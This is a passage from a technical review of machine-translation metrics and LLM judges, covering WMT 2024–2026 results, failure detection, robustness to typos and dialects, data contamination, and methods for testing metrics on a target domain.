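Lavie and colleagues attribute these losses to the references, but the difference in languages may also have affected the results. Several small LLM judges that received no references gained between 0.16 and 0.20 on the pairs with poor references, probably because they handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. But GPT-4.1, which didn't use references either, lost just 0.030, so a general difference in difficulty can't easily explain a loss of 0.15.

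Better references may also have helped string-based metrics in 2025. The 2024 data fit this idea, although they cover only three language pairs. The reference came second of 15 in the raters' ranking for Japanese–Chinese, and YiSi-1 beat COMET-22 at the system level by 0.835 to 0.813. For Spanish, the reference came eighth of 15, and COMET-22 beat YiSi-1 by 0.778 to 0.609.

However, the Spanish reference was probably better than its rank. For speech, the raters compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors, while the human translators had worked from correct text. The reference averaged 2.42 penalty points on speech but no more than 0.20 on any other kind of text. If raters penalise the reference for correctly translating what the speaker said, they will disagree with any metric that rewards similarity to the reference. This mistake in the rating set-up may therefore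 explain some of the string-based metrics' weakness in 2024.

The good result for chrF in 2025 is relevant to choosing a metric mainly when good reference translations exist. A company that wants to score translations of incoming customer messages has none, so it cannot use chrF.

### Ties, languages and length

The choice of statistic doesn't explain the reversal for whole systems. When Lavie and colleagues replaced SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy, chrF still scored higher than COMET-22, at 0.783 versus 0.701, compared with 0.789 versus 0.709 under SPA.

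They did not run a similar check for segments, where the share of ties may have mattered. In 2024, about half of the pairs were tied on average, mostly pairs of faultless translations, and a metric earned credit for scoring them as equal. COMET-22 can do this to some extent, but chrF will often score them far apart because one uses more of the reference's words. In 2025, raters had 100 points to choose from and gave tied scores much less often, so COMET-22 lost most of this advantage. Recalculating both years' accuracies on untied pairs alone would test this explanation, and WMT has published the data.

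The organisers used chrF to pick the passages for rating, which could also have affected chrF's own result, though the direction is unclear. The selection removed passages on which chrF's scores would hardly have differed, which should help chrF. But it also kept passages that allow many good wordings, which chrF handles badly.

Some evidence suggests that the new languages put trained metrics at a disadvantage. In 2024, GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge not trained on human ratings, was in the top group for ranking systems that translated into Spanish and Chinese, but behind many trained metrics for German. Freitag and colleagues suggest that trained metrics were at a disadvantage on the Spanish and Chinese pairs because no ratings existed for them. Many more pairs were new in 2025. Lavie and colleagues report that chrF did about as well as MetricX-25 on a separate set of translations between European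 and African languages.

Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics tend to give low scores to all translations into languages with little training data. This does no harm when every output is in the requested language, since it lowers all the scores alike. But when some systems translate into a related language with more training data, the metric may score those outputs higher than translations into the requested language.

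But trained metrics were weak in 2025 on better-known languages too. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) re-scored 25,824 of the rated outputs with three trained metrics that used no references. The outputs covered seven language pairs and left out Bhojpuri, Maasai, Egyptian Arabic and Serbian. MetricX-24 picked the translation that raters preferred in 58.3% of comparisons, CometKiwi-XL in 56.6% and xCOMET-XL in 55.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Without chrF's results on the same outputs, it is unclear whether the reversal itself extends to these languages.

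Long passages may be another cause. Kanojia and colleagues took the raters' favourite translation of each of 1,409 passages. Human raters gave these translations an average of 94.2 out of 100, but xCOMET-XL gave them 0.517 out of 1. It also marked an average of 6.77 errors per passage, while a human rater marked 0.72. This is consistent with the earlier finding that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave top scores to translations of more than 400 characters. A uniform penalty for length would not change which translation of a passage ranks higher, but if the metric finds half a dozen false errors in every long translation, one real mistake makes little difference to the score.

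Lavie and colleagues call the reversal surprising and ask for further analysis. They think some of the unexpected results were likely caused by the harder texts, longer passages, wider range of languages and switch to ESA, but no test has yet separated the effects of these changes.

### Finding translations nobody could use

A metric's average agreement with human ratings across good and bad outputs doesn't show whether it detects complete failures. In 2025, some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or into Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. These systems reached the human raters because the automatic scores used to choose entrants had not revealed any serious problem.

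Lavie and colleagues count a translation as catastrophic if a rater gave it fewer than 10 points out of 100. A metric flags a translation when it scores that translation below a threshold. Precision here is the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic, and recall is the share of catastrophic translations that the metric flags. The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall with the same formula as in BERTScore.

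For each metric and language, the organisers used the threshold with the highest F1. They chose it on the same data they used for evaluation, so the results are somewhat optimistic. For comparison, they did the same with a second rater's scores.

| | Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% | 15% |
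| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% | 36% | 10% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 44% | 12% |
| Output-only sentinel | 80% | 54% | 32% | 41% | 11% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 13% |

The metrics' scores in the Arabic column look good mainly because failure was so common. If a share b of the translations is catastrophic, a program that flags everything has a precision of b and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). Many metrics got exactly 76% on Arabic, as did the source-only sentinel. This suggests that flagging everything was their best option, and that about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. COMET-22's 79% is therefore only three points above the score for flagging everything, while the second rater found nearly every failure.

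Serbian is more informative because catastrophic translations were rare there, at most about 4% by the same formula. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 came closest to the second rater. chrF did very badly, which is odd because a text in Latin script shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score near zero. Perhaps the first rater gave some of the Latin-script translations more than 10 points, which would turn many of chrF's flags into false alarms. On Russian, even the second rater reached only 13%, so the two raters rarely agreed on which translations were catastrophic, and the metrics' low figures there mean little.

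How well a metric ranked translation systems did not predict how well it found failures. CometKiwi was nearly useless for ranking systems but better than COMET-22 at finding failures in Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian. GEMBA-v2 was among the best at ranking systems but scored only 29% at finding failures in Serbian. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a separate test for other kinds of failure, including empty and mixed-language outputs.

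### Wrong languages again in 2026

Kanojia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built references for WMT's 2026 test. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents with up to five kinds of prompt, and used MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL to pick the best version of each. A language identification program then found that 154 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

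Nine of the 154 were false alarms, because the program misidentified Indonesian as Malay. The rest came from metrics that receive a source and an output but no instruction about the language, so they give a fluent and faithful Russian translation a high score.

Choosing the version that most resembled the other leading candidates still left 87 documents in the wrong language, because several models had made the same mistake. What worked was to subtract a penalty from a candidate's standardised score:

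adjusted score = score − 3 × the program's confidence that the language is wrong

The penalty removed every wrong-language case the program could detect, and 162 came back without it. The wrong-language versions had scored only slightly better than the best correct-language ones, so the penalty barely worsened MetricX scores. However, it depends on the program and also lowers the ranking of translations that are correctly in Indonesian.

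The 2026 human ratings showed a second weakness. When MetricX had picked a translation by a leading general-purpose model, raters scored it within two points of the strongest systems, but they scored its picks from open models specialised in translation 14 to 17 points below those systems. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems to the same metrics, which would explain why MetricX rated these translations more favourably than the raters did.

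### Whether the reversal held

WMT presented its 2026 results in Budapest at the end of October. Machine Translate's programme page, *WMT26*, lists the official findings on metrics under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The title emphasises small language models with public weights, but it doesn't show whether chrF and YiSi-1 beat COMET-22 again. According to WMT, the organisers had planned to run all three again as baselines, which would allow a direct comparison.

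Even that comparison would not isolate the cause of the 2025 result, because the benchmark changed again. Raters used contrastive ESA for the first time, and the number of language pairs rose to 21. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe entering an LLM judge that they had developed on English–Chinese and English–German ratings. They had to apply it to languages such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, for which no ratings existed. For Northern Sámi, they made a substitute test by damaging 1,000 segments with random insertions, omissions and punctuation errors. They admit that this test is nowhere near equivalent to real ratings, and that nobody could know in advance how the new rating method would affect the scores.

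The switch to corrected or selected machine translations as references should affect chrF most. Kanojia and colleagues tested chrF with their machine-made references on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. Its ranking of 30 systems agreed with the human ratings at a Kendall's tau of 0.83, against 0.82 with the human translations as references. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.83 means that chrF and the raters ordered more than nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. So chrF still ranked systems well on part of the 2026 data, and good machine translations were an adequate substitute for human ones. But the machine-made references favoured GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them. chrF ranked it first, while the raters placed it eighth.

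## Language models as judges

An LLM judge can work without reference texts or human ratings to train on, so it is an obvious choice for a language or field that has neither. It has also trained on far more text than the models inside BERTScore and COMET, which should help with rare words and typos.

### From a prompt to a score

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt. It contains an instruction to act as a helpful and honest assistant, a description of the task, a definition of one criterion, such as completeness, and a request for a whole number from 1 to 5. A program extracts the number from the model's reply. A system's score is the average of these numbers over its outputs.

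Other prompts are closer to what human raters receive. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that got the raters' own instructions, with a description of each level from 1 to 7, and scored each criterion separately. A judge may also label each answer only "correct" or "incorrect", and a system's score is then the share of its answers labelled correct.

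Some replies contain no usable answer, for instance because the model refuses to rate a sensitive text. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) replaced such replies with random judgments, so a model that often refuses looks like a poor judge.

Users can also combine several judges. For each text, Li and colleagues predict how likely each of ten judges is to agree with a human, using features such as length, difficulty and topic. They keep the most reliable judges and compute

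score = Σ(reliability × judge's score) / Σ(reliability)

If three judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of 5, 4 and 2, the average weighted by reliability is 3.95, compared with a plain average of 3.67. Weighting scores this way agreed better with human ratings than single judges or fixed groups did. But the reliability predictor was trained on human ratings, and the test texts came from the same datasets as its training texts. The method therefore depends again on domains that people have rated, as trained metrics do.

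### How the argument changes

Vu and colleagues worried about words that are missing from the pretraining text. Few English words are missing when a model is trained on much of the web, but the amount of training text may vary by language and field.

Developers of most judges don't disclose the training text, so researchers can no longer check whether a benchmark resembles it. That rules out computing vocabulary overlap, as Zouhar and colleagues did between news and medical abstracts. The training text may even include the benchmark's human ratings.

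Familiar wording can also affect a judge's score directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that GPT-4 rates its own answers higher than people do and favours text it could plausibly have written. Correct but unusual wording, such as dialect, could lose points for that reason.

### Typos and informal spelling

The case that judges have largely removed the vocabulary problem is strongest for English spelling. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each response supported the first person, the second or neither.

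The researchers then added noise and counted how often a judge's verdict differed from its own verdict on the clean text. The table gives these percentages at the noise level they consider closest to real user text, where about 30% of words have a typo, such as a missing letter or a neighbouring key pressed by mistake.

| Judge | Released | Punctuation and capitals lost | Informal spelling | Typos | All three |
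|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Noise hardly changes the verdicts of the two judges from 2026. GPT-5.4's verdicts change at about the same rate for every kind of noise. With typos, 30 changed from "neither" to one of the two people, and 24 changed the other way. Ordinary inconsistency between runs would also produce similar numbers in both directions, so typos may cause even fewer changes than the table shows.

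Llama 3.1 8B changed its label from "neither" to a person 240 times and from a person to "neither" twice. Averaging over many responses doesn't cancel such a one-sided error. Typos alone raised the share of responses that Llama classified as supporting one person from about 45% to 51%, so a system whose text contained more typos would appear more biased.

These figures measure stability rather than correctness, because nobody rated the noisy texts. The task is also coarse, so a judge could keep the same verdict on who lacked stamina and still lower a quality score by a point. The noise was far milder than the visual attack that made BERTScore fail, so the two results are not directly comparable.

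### Dialects and languages with little text

Recognising a misspelt word is easier than knowing whether native speakers would accept it. When judging text in Bengali dialects, for example, Gemma 3 27B marked down a spelling that the human rater accepted.

Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, shows a similar gap. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the judges' scores had a Spearman correlation with native speakers' scores of 0.462 for grammar and 0.334 for coherence, but only 0.162 for whether the text was correct Bashkir. The p-value of 0.11 for the last correlation implies about 100 rated texts, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.35. The judges also ranked a GPT-2 model above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for correct Bashkir, while native speakers ranked them the other way round.

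In a broader test by Kocmi and colleagues, people rated 16 systems' answers to 46 open-ended questions in ten languages, and judges from 2025 or earlier rated the same answers. The first column below shows how many pairs of systems each judge ranked in the same order as the human raters did. The other columns show tie-calibrated accuracy on single answers.

| Judge | Systems | Following instructions | Coherence | Naturalness |
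|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 95% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 59% | 59% | 54% |
| Command A | 93% | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91% | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 44% | 47% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

As with translations that year, large models ranked whole systems much better than single answers. The weakest systems made ranking systems easier. Average human ratings ranged from 4.27 to 6.13 out of 7, but the ten best systems were within 0.26 points of each other. The accuracies on single answers are hard to interpret without knowing how often the human ratings tied. Comparing accuracies across criteria is safer, and all six judges did worst on naturalness, which most requires a feel for the language.

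On summaries of product and restaurant reviews, GPT-4.1 ranked 91% of system pairs correctly but gave a perfect score to almost every output of four to nine systems. Those perfect scores would not have helped someone choose between two of the summaries. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the good system rankings may reflect irrelevant features of the text.

Judges that are weak in some languages can be given only English to read. In *M-GATE* (2026), a model translates English text into another language and back, and the judges see only the English. The average rating from three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three people, and the correlation was no lower for languages with little text. Individual people agreed with each other at about 0.71, which the paper says the judges at least matched. That comparison favors the judges, because averages contain less noise than single ratings.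 By the Spearman-Brown formula, two panels of three such people would agree at 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88, so the judges were still behind. The method can also miss unnatural wording in the other language if the English comes back intact.

The evidence on dialects is mixed. In *DiaLLM* (2026), the judge Phi-4 broadly agreed with people on which training method produced more recognisably British or Indian English. In *DialectLLM* (2026), judges were poor at rating dialect features even with human annotations as a guide, and the paper advises using their scores only to compare similar models. Being able to use a dialect isn't enough to make a model a good judge of it. Gemini 2 did well on the tasks in *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation*, but the researchers dropped it as a judge.

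Some measures make judges look better than they are. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for four Arabic dialects were mostly less than one point from the human average. If most translations deserve a 4, a judge that always gives a 4 would also come that close. The gap was larger for the weakest of the three systems, as it would be with such a judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports that, across languages, judges often agreed with each other because they labelled nearly everything safe.

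Few studies examine these languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing papers from before mid-November 2025. Of the 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those relied on a single judge.

### Questions about local facts

A language model used as a judge may handle a language well but lack knowledge of the places and people a text mentions. For *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), native speakers from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine wrote questions about facts that are well known in their own country but not abroad, including some questions about a photograph. Language models answered in the local language or in English, and two people checked each answer.

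The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer and the evaluated model's answer, and the judge labelled that last answer "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives Spearman correlations for systems and, for single answers, the version of Pearson's r used with yes-or-no ratings.

| Metric | Systems: text | Systems: photographs | Answers: text | Answers: photographs |
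|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.807 |
| BLEURT | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.552 | 0.450 |
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.409 |

The judge has the highest correlation with human ratings in every comparison. Its correlation of 0.790 on single answers is better than it may look, because here it means that the judge and the raters gave the same verdict on about 90% of answers. The system-level correlations seem more impressive than they are, because there were only about five systems for each kind of question, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation by just 0.1.

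In this test, the judge accepted a wrong answer less often in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian (2 to 3% of cases) than in English (7 to 9%). It also didn't clearly favour its own answers. In Czech, it marked 57.4% of them correct, while the raters accepted 58.7%.

But the judge was given the correct answer, so the task was mostly to match names. That also explains why chrF did well on the text questions. The test is weak evidence of how well a judge does when it must rely on its own knowledge. When Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions itself, it got 60% right in Czech and 48% in Slovak by its own marking, so without the correct answers it would probably have accepted many of its own wrong answers.

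### Expert fields

The widest comparison of judges with human raters is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection by Bavaresco and colleagues of 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items. They tested 11 models available in 2024. GPT-4o, among the best, had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 where raters chose between categories, and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 where they gave graded scores. Its kappa was 0.84 on one set of instruction-following examples but only 0.01 on the safety of medical answers, where many models gave explanations instead of a judgment. Changing the prompt or asking for reasoning first did not consistently improve the results.

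On graded ratings, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as the models do. However, the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the texts could explain the gap. Both groups rated the safety of the same conversations in DICES-350, and GPT-4o's agreement with each was similarly poor, with a kappa of −0.20 for experts and −0.22 for crowd workers.

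Zouhar and colleagues found a sharper drop on medical abstracts when they tested GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a translation score. The name of their version, GEMBA-DAV3, suggests that it used OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003.

| GEMBA version | Tau on WMT | Tau on abstracts | Gain on WMT | Gain on abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
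| Without reference | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.080 | 0.005 |

The gains over the average string-based metric disappear. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain this because the model's training data are not public. Its training data may have included similar WMT ratings, or the model may have been weak on medical language.

Tied scores are another possible cause. A judge that scores in round numbers probably produces more ties on the medical abstracts, where most segments had no errors. Depending on how the calculation treats ties, they can lower tau for a judge but not for BERTScore, whose scores rarely tie. Researchers could check this without the training data by counting GEMBA's ties in each domain.

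Newer results suggest that medical vocabulary is no longer the main obstacle. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking documentation, which presumably contains many drug names and abbreviations. Agreement fell to 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, such as diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other at 0.57 to 0.73 on such tasks, so much of the shortfall reflects disagreement among experts.

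Model judges can still miss errors that experts look for. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each checked 200 answers against a reference, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them at a kappa of 0.649. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. The judges relied more on wording shared with the reference, a weakness also found in string-based metrics, and often missed errors of context.

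Agreement also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, since one that detects missing facts may not detect an unsafe treatment.

### Ratings the judge may have seen

WMT publishes its outputs and human ratings so that others can test metrics on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists ways such data can reach a language model. For example, developers may collect the files with the rest of the web or train on articles that discuss the examples. A model that had learned the published ratings could agree with the raters on the benchmark without being able to judge new text.

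Knowing how human ratings are distributed could also help a judge match them. *DCR* (2025) gives the example of a model that favours the answer "neutral" because it has learned that 70% of the sentences in a dataset have that label. A judge could similarly have learned that most WMT translations get high scores.

COMET's developers know which ratings they trained on and can test on later ones, but users of a closed model can't do this with confidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which tests a rating model with secret training data, could only look for indirect signs of contamination, such as a fall in performance on material published after a model's training ended.

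JUDGE-BENCH reports a drop in correlation that could be read this way. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of translations from two years of WMT.

| Judge | English–German, 2020 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2020 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
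| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The older ratings had been public for longer, so the models had more chance to learn them. But the older ratings are also less noisy. Bavaresco and colleagues had several raters' scores for each translation from 2020 and apparently only one for 2023. If raters are about equally consistent, then approximately

correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × one rater's correlation with the average

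In the 2020 data, a single rater's correlation with the average rating was 0.81 for English–German and 0.62 for Chinese–English. GPT-4o's correlation with a single rater would therefore have been about 0.51 for German and 0.33 for Chinese, instead of 0.63 and 0.54. Rater noise explains less than a third of the fall for German and more than half for Chinese.

Contamination could account for some of the rest, but so could better translation systems, whose outputs differ less in quality. Running chrF on both years would help separate these explanations. Because chrF cannot have learned the ratings, there would be little reason to suspect that the judges had learned them if chrF's correlation fell by a similar proportion.

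## How to test a metric on the text it will be used on

The medical abstracts that Zouhar and colleagues used differed from WMT's text in domain, languages, systems and raters, and the 2025 benchmark changed nearly everything. When several factors change together, it is hard to tell why a metric agrees less well with raters. A test planned in advance can hold most of these factors constant.

### The crossed design

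In a crossed design, every system translates text from every domain, and the same people rate all of it by the same method. A hospital that wants a metric for patient leaflets could proceed as follows.

1. Ten systems, some weak and some strong, translate passages from news and from leaflets.
2. The same raters score both kinds of text in mixed order, so that a strict or tired afternoon affects both alike. All of them also rate a small set of control translations, which exposes unreliable raters. Lavie and colleagues report that WMT did this in 2025.
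3. A pilot round shows how widely the ratings spread in each domain. If the leaflet translations are too alike, the hospital adds weaker systems, or compares them with a subset of the news translations that has a similar spread.
4. At least one metric from each family scores every translation, with chrF as the string-based baseline.
5. A program measures how unfamiliar each passage is, for example as the share of its words that never occur in a large sample of benchmark text.

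The last step matters because passages within a domain differ in how unfamiliar they are. Some news passages are full of rare names and some leaflets use only everyday words, so the two domains overlap on a scale of unfamiliarity. The hospital can then plot the metric's error against that scale.

To do so, it needs errors in the units of the ratings. It fits a line to the news data,

predicted rating = a + b × metric score

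and applies the same line to the leaflets. The error for a passage is its rating minus the prediction. Part of this error belongs to the rater. If two people rate every translation, half the variance of the differences between them estimates the variance of one person's errors. Suppose the prediction errors have a spread of 20 points, a variance of 400, and the two raters' scores differ with a spread of 21 points, a variance of 441. Subtracting half of 441 from 400 leaves about 180, so the metric's own errors have a spread of about 13 points. These errors also shrink when all the translations are about equally good, because any guess near the average is then close. That is another reason to match the spreads.

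If errors grow with the share of unfamiliar words, and the relationship is the same in both domains, vocabulary is the likely cause. If errors are larger on leaflets even where the words are familiar, the cause may be the style of the text or the raters' standards. If chrF's errors follow the same pattern as COMET's, the passages may be harder for both people and programs to judge.

WMT's 2025 data come close to this design, because within each language pair the same systems translated text from every domain and the raters used one method. Fourteen of the pairs also have two ratings per translation. The data are public, so anyone could plot errors against vocabulary. But none of the domains (news, stories, social media and video transcripts) is highly specialised. A researcher could add a specialised domain by running the same systems on leaflets and hiring the same raters, as long as the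 leaflet passages were selected for difficulty in the same way.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with raters on news and 0.4 on leaflets. Fisher's transformation is a standard tool for calculating how many ratings it would take to show that the drop isn't chance. It turns a correlation into a number whose sampling error hardly depends on the size of the correlation.

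1. The transformation is z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]. It gives 0.549 for r = 0.5 and 0.424 for r = 0.4, a difference of 0.126.
2. With n independent segments in each domain, the standard error of that difference is √[2 / (n − 3)].
3. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Solving for n gives n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.126)², or about 1,000 segments per domain.

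The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

| Correlations to tell apart | Segments needed per domain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | about 280 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.45 | about 3,800 |

The rated segments must be independent, but in most benchmarks they aren't. Rating 20 translations of each of 50 passages gives 1,000 ratings, but a hard passage lowers all 20 of its scores. A rough correction from survey sampling, designed for averages, is to divide the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per passage and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same passage. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 208 independent ones.

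Rating one translation each of 1,000 different passages would solve that problem, but a metric could then score well just by predicting which passages are hard to translate. A reasonable compromise is to rate two systems' translations of every passage and correlate the differences between their human ratings with the differences between their metric scores. In the trial of contrastive ESA, raters needed 77.8 seconds per translation when they rated one at a time. At that speed, the 2,000 ratings required for each domain would take one person 43 hours. Experts cost far more. In a medical example, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, assume five minutes per rating and $500 an hour. At those rates, 2,000 ratings would cost about $83,000.

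Comparing two metrics on the same segments takes fewer ratings because both are tested on the same passages and against the same rater errors. If the two metrics' scores correlate at 0.7, the usual formula for correlations that share a variable gives about 360 segments to tell a correlation with human ratings of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Showing that COMET's lead over chrF shrinks by 0.1 between two domains takes about 720 segments in each. This takes fewer ratings than comparing COMET's correlations directly and is less sensitive to range restriction.

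### Where a typo should lower the score

Few users have the resources for a full crossed design. The substitute that takes the least work is to damage text that people have already rated, as Vu and colleagues did with WMT's references. The result is meaningful only if the tester has decided beforehand how a good metric should respond, which depends on where the damage is.

| Place of the typo | What the score should do | Reason |
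|---|---|---|
| Output | Fall slightly | The reader sees the flaw |
| Reference | Stay the same | The output has not changed |
| Source | Stay the same if the output gives the intended meaning | The writer made the mistake, not the system |

A metric can lower its score for a typo without being fragile, but the size of the drop matters. By MQM's weights, a plain misspelling should lower the score about a fifth as much as a serious mistranslation. A typo that turns 15 mg into 51 mg is a serious mistranslation and should be scored as one. An accepted dialect spelling isn't a typo, so it shouldn't lower the score.

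A tester who adds misspellings to outputs can't rely on the original ratings and should have people rate at least a few dozen of the altered copies. The penalties for each typo may not simply add up, because one typo is a minor flaw but thirty can make a message look untrustworthy or unreadable. Even with new ratings, misspelled news text still has the terms and rating standards of news.

### Paired tests

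A paired test makes two changes to a text, one that should alter the metric's score and one that shouldn't, and checks whether the score changes only for the first. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates for such changes, covering six tasks. Each template targets one criterion. One fluency template deletes stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), which should lower the score from a metric that measures fluency. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) summarises the finding that existing metrics failed many simple tests of this kind and disagreed with the scores people gave. It adds that the templates can help a user pick a metric that is strong on a particular property.

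*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into two measures, sensitivity and stability. It first puts all scores on a common scale. Sensitivity is the share of texts whose score falls after a harmful change. Stability is 1 minus the average size of the score change, up or down, after a harmless one. A language model devises the harmful changes for each dataset, while the harmless ones come from a fixed list that includes rephrasing, reordering and replacing words with synonyms.

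Here is an invented example with three texts.

| | Original | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Text 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Text 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The score falls after two of the three harmful changes, so sensitivity is 67%. The harmless changes move the scores by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.02, an average of 0.047, so stability is 1 − 0.047 = 0.95. Despite this high stability, the metric lowered the second text's score by 0.10 for a harmless change and raised it by 0.02 for a harmful one. A metric that gave every text the same score would have a stability of 1. Stability should therefore always be read alongside the size of the drops after harmful changes. The Swiss German triple test avoids the problem by requiring, for every item, that a change in meaning move the score more than a change in spelling does.

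Paired tests need few or no ratings, and the tester can build them from the user's own text. But someone has to invent the errors, and modern systems seldom make some of them, such as dropping every "the". A metric can therefore pass all 34 templates and still miss the mistakes that systems make in practice. A person also needs to check the changes meant to be harmless, since a synonym that works in one sentence may be wrong in a legal or medical one.

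### Challenge sets at WMT

A challenge set is a larger, public collection of such difficult cases. At WMT, outside teams build the sets, developers and organisers run their metrics on them, and the teams then analyse the scores. Lavie and colleagues describe four sets from 2025.

| Challenge set | What it tests | Language pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | Translations that start well and then drift off | 3 | 3,326 |
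| GAMBIT+ | Gender bias | 33 | 289,443 |
| MSLC25 | Poor translations and odd cases | 2 | 369 |
| SSA-MTE | African languages | 11 | 12,769 |

CoDrift's outputs begin as faithful translations and continue with fluent text unrelated to the source. Metrics that don't use reference translations, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often gave these outputs high scores. This matters to users whose systems sometimes add material, because average agreement with human ratings would hardly reflect this problem on a benchmark where such outputs are rare.

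GAMBIT+ is a very large paired test. Its English, Turkish and Finnish sources mention a person's occupation but not their gender. Each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same, so a fair metric should score the two almost equally. Every metric analysed showed a statistically significant difference, but with more than 8,500 sources per language pair even a trivial difference would be significant, so the size of the difference is more useful. The average gap was under 4% for several entries related to COMET and over 70% for rankedCOMET, which converts COMET-22's scores to ranks. That conversion can stretch small score differences, which may explain some of the gap. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

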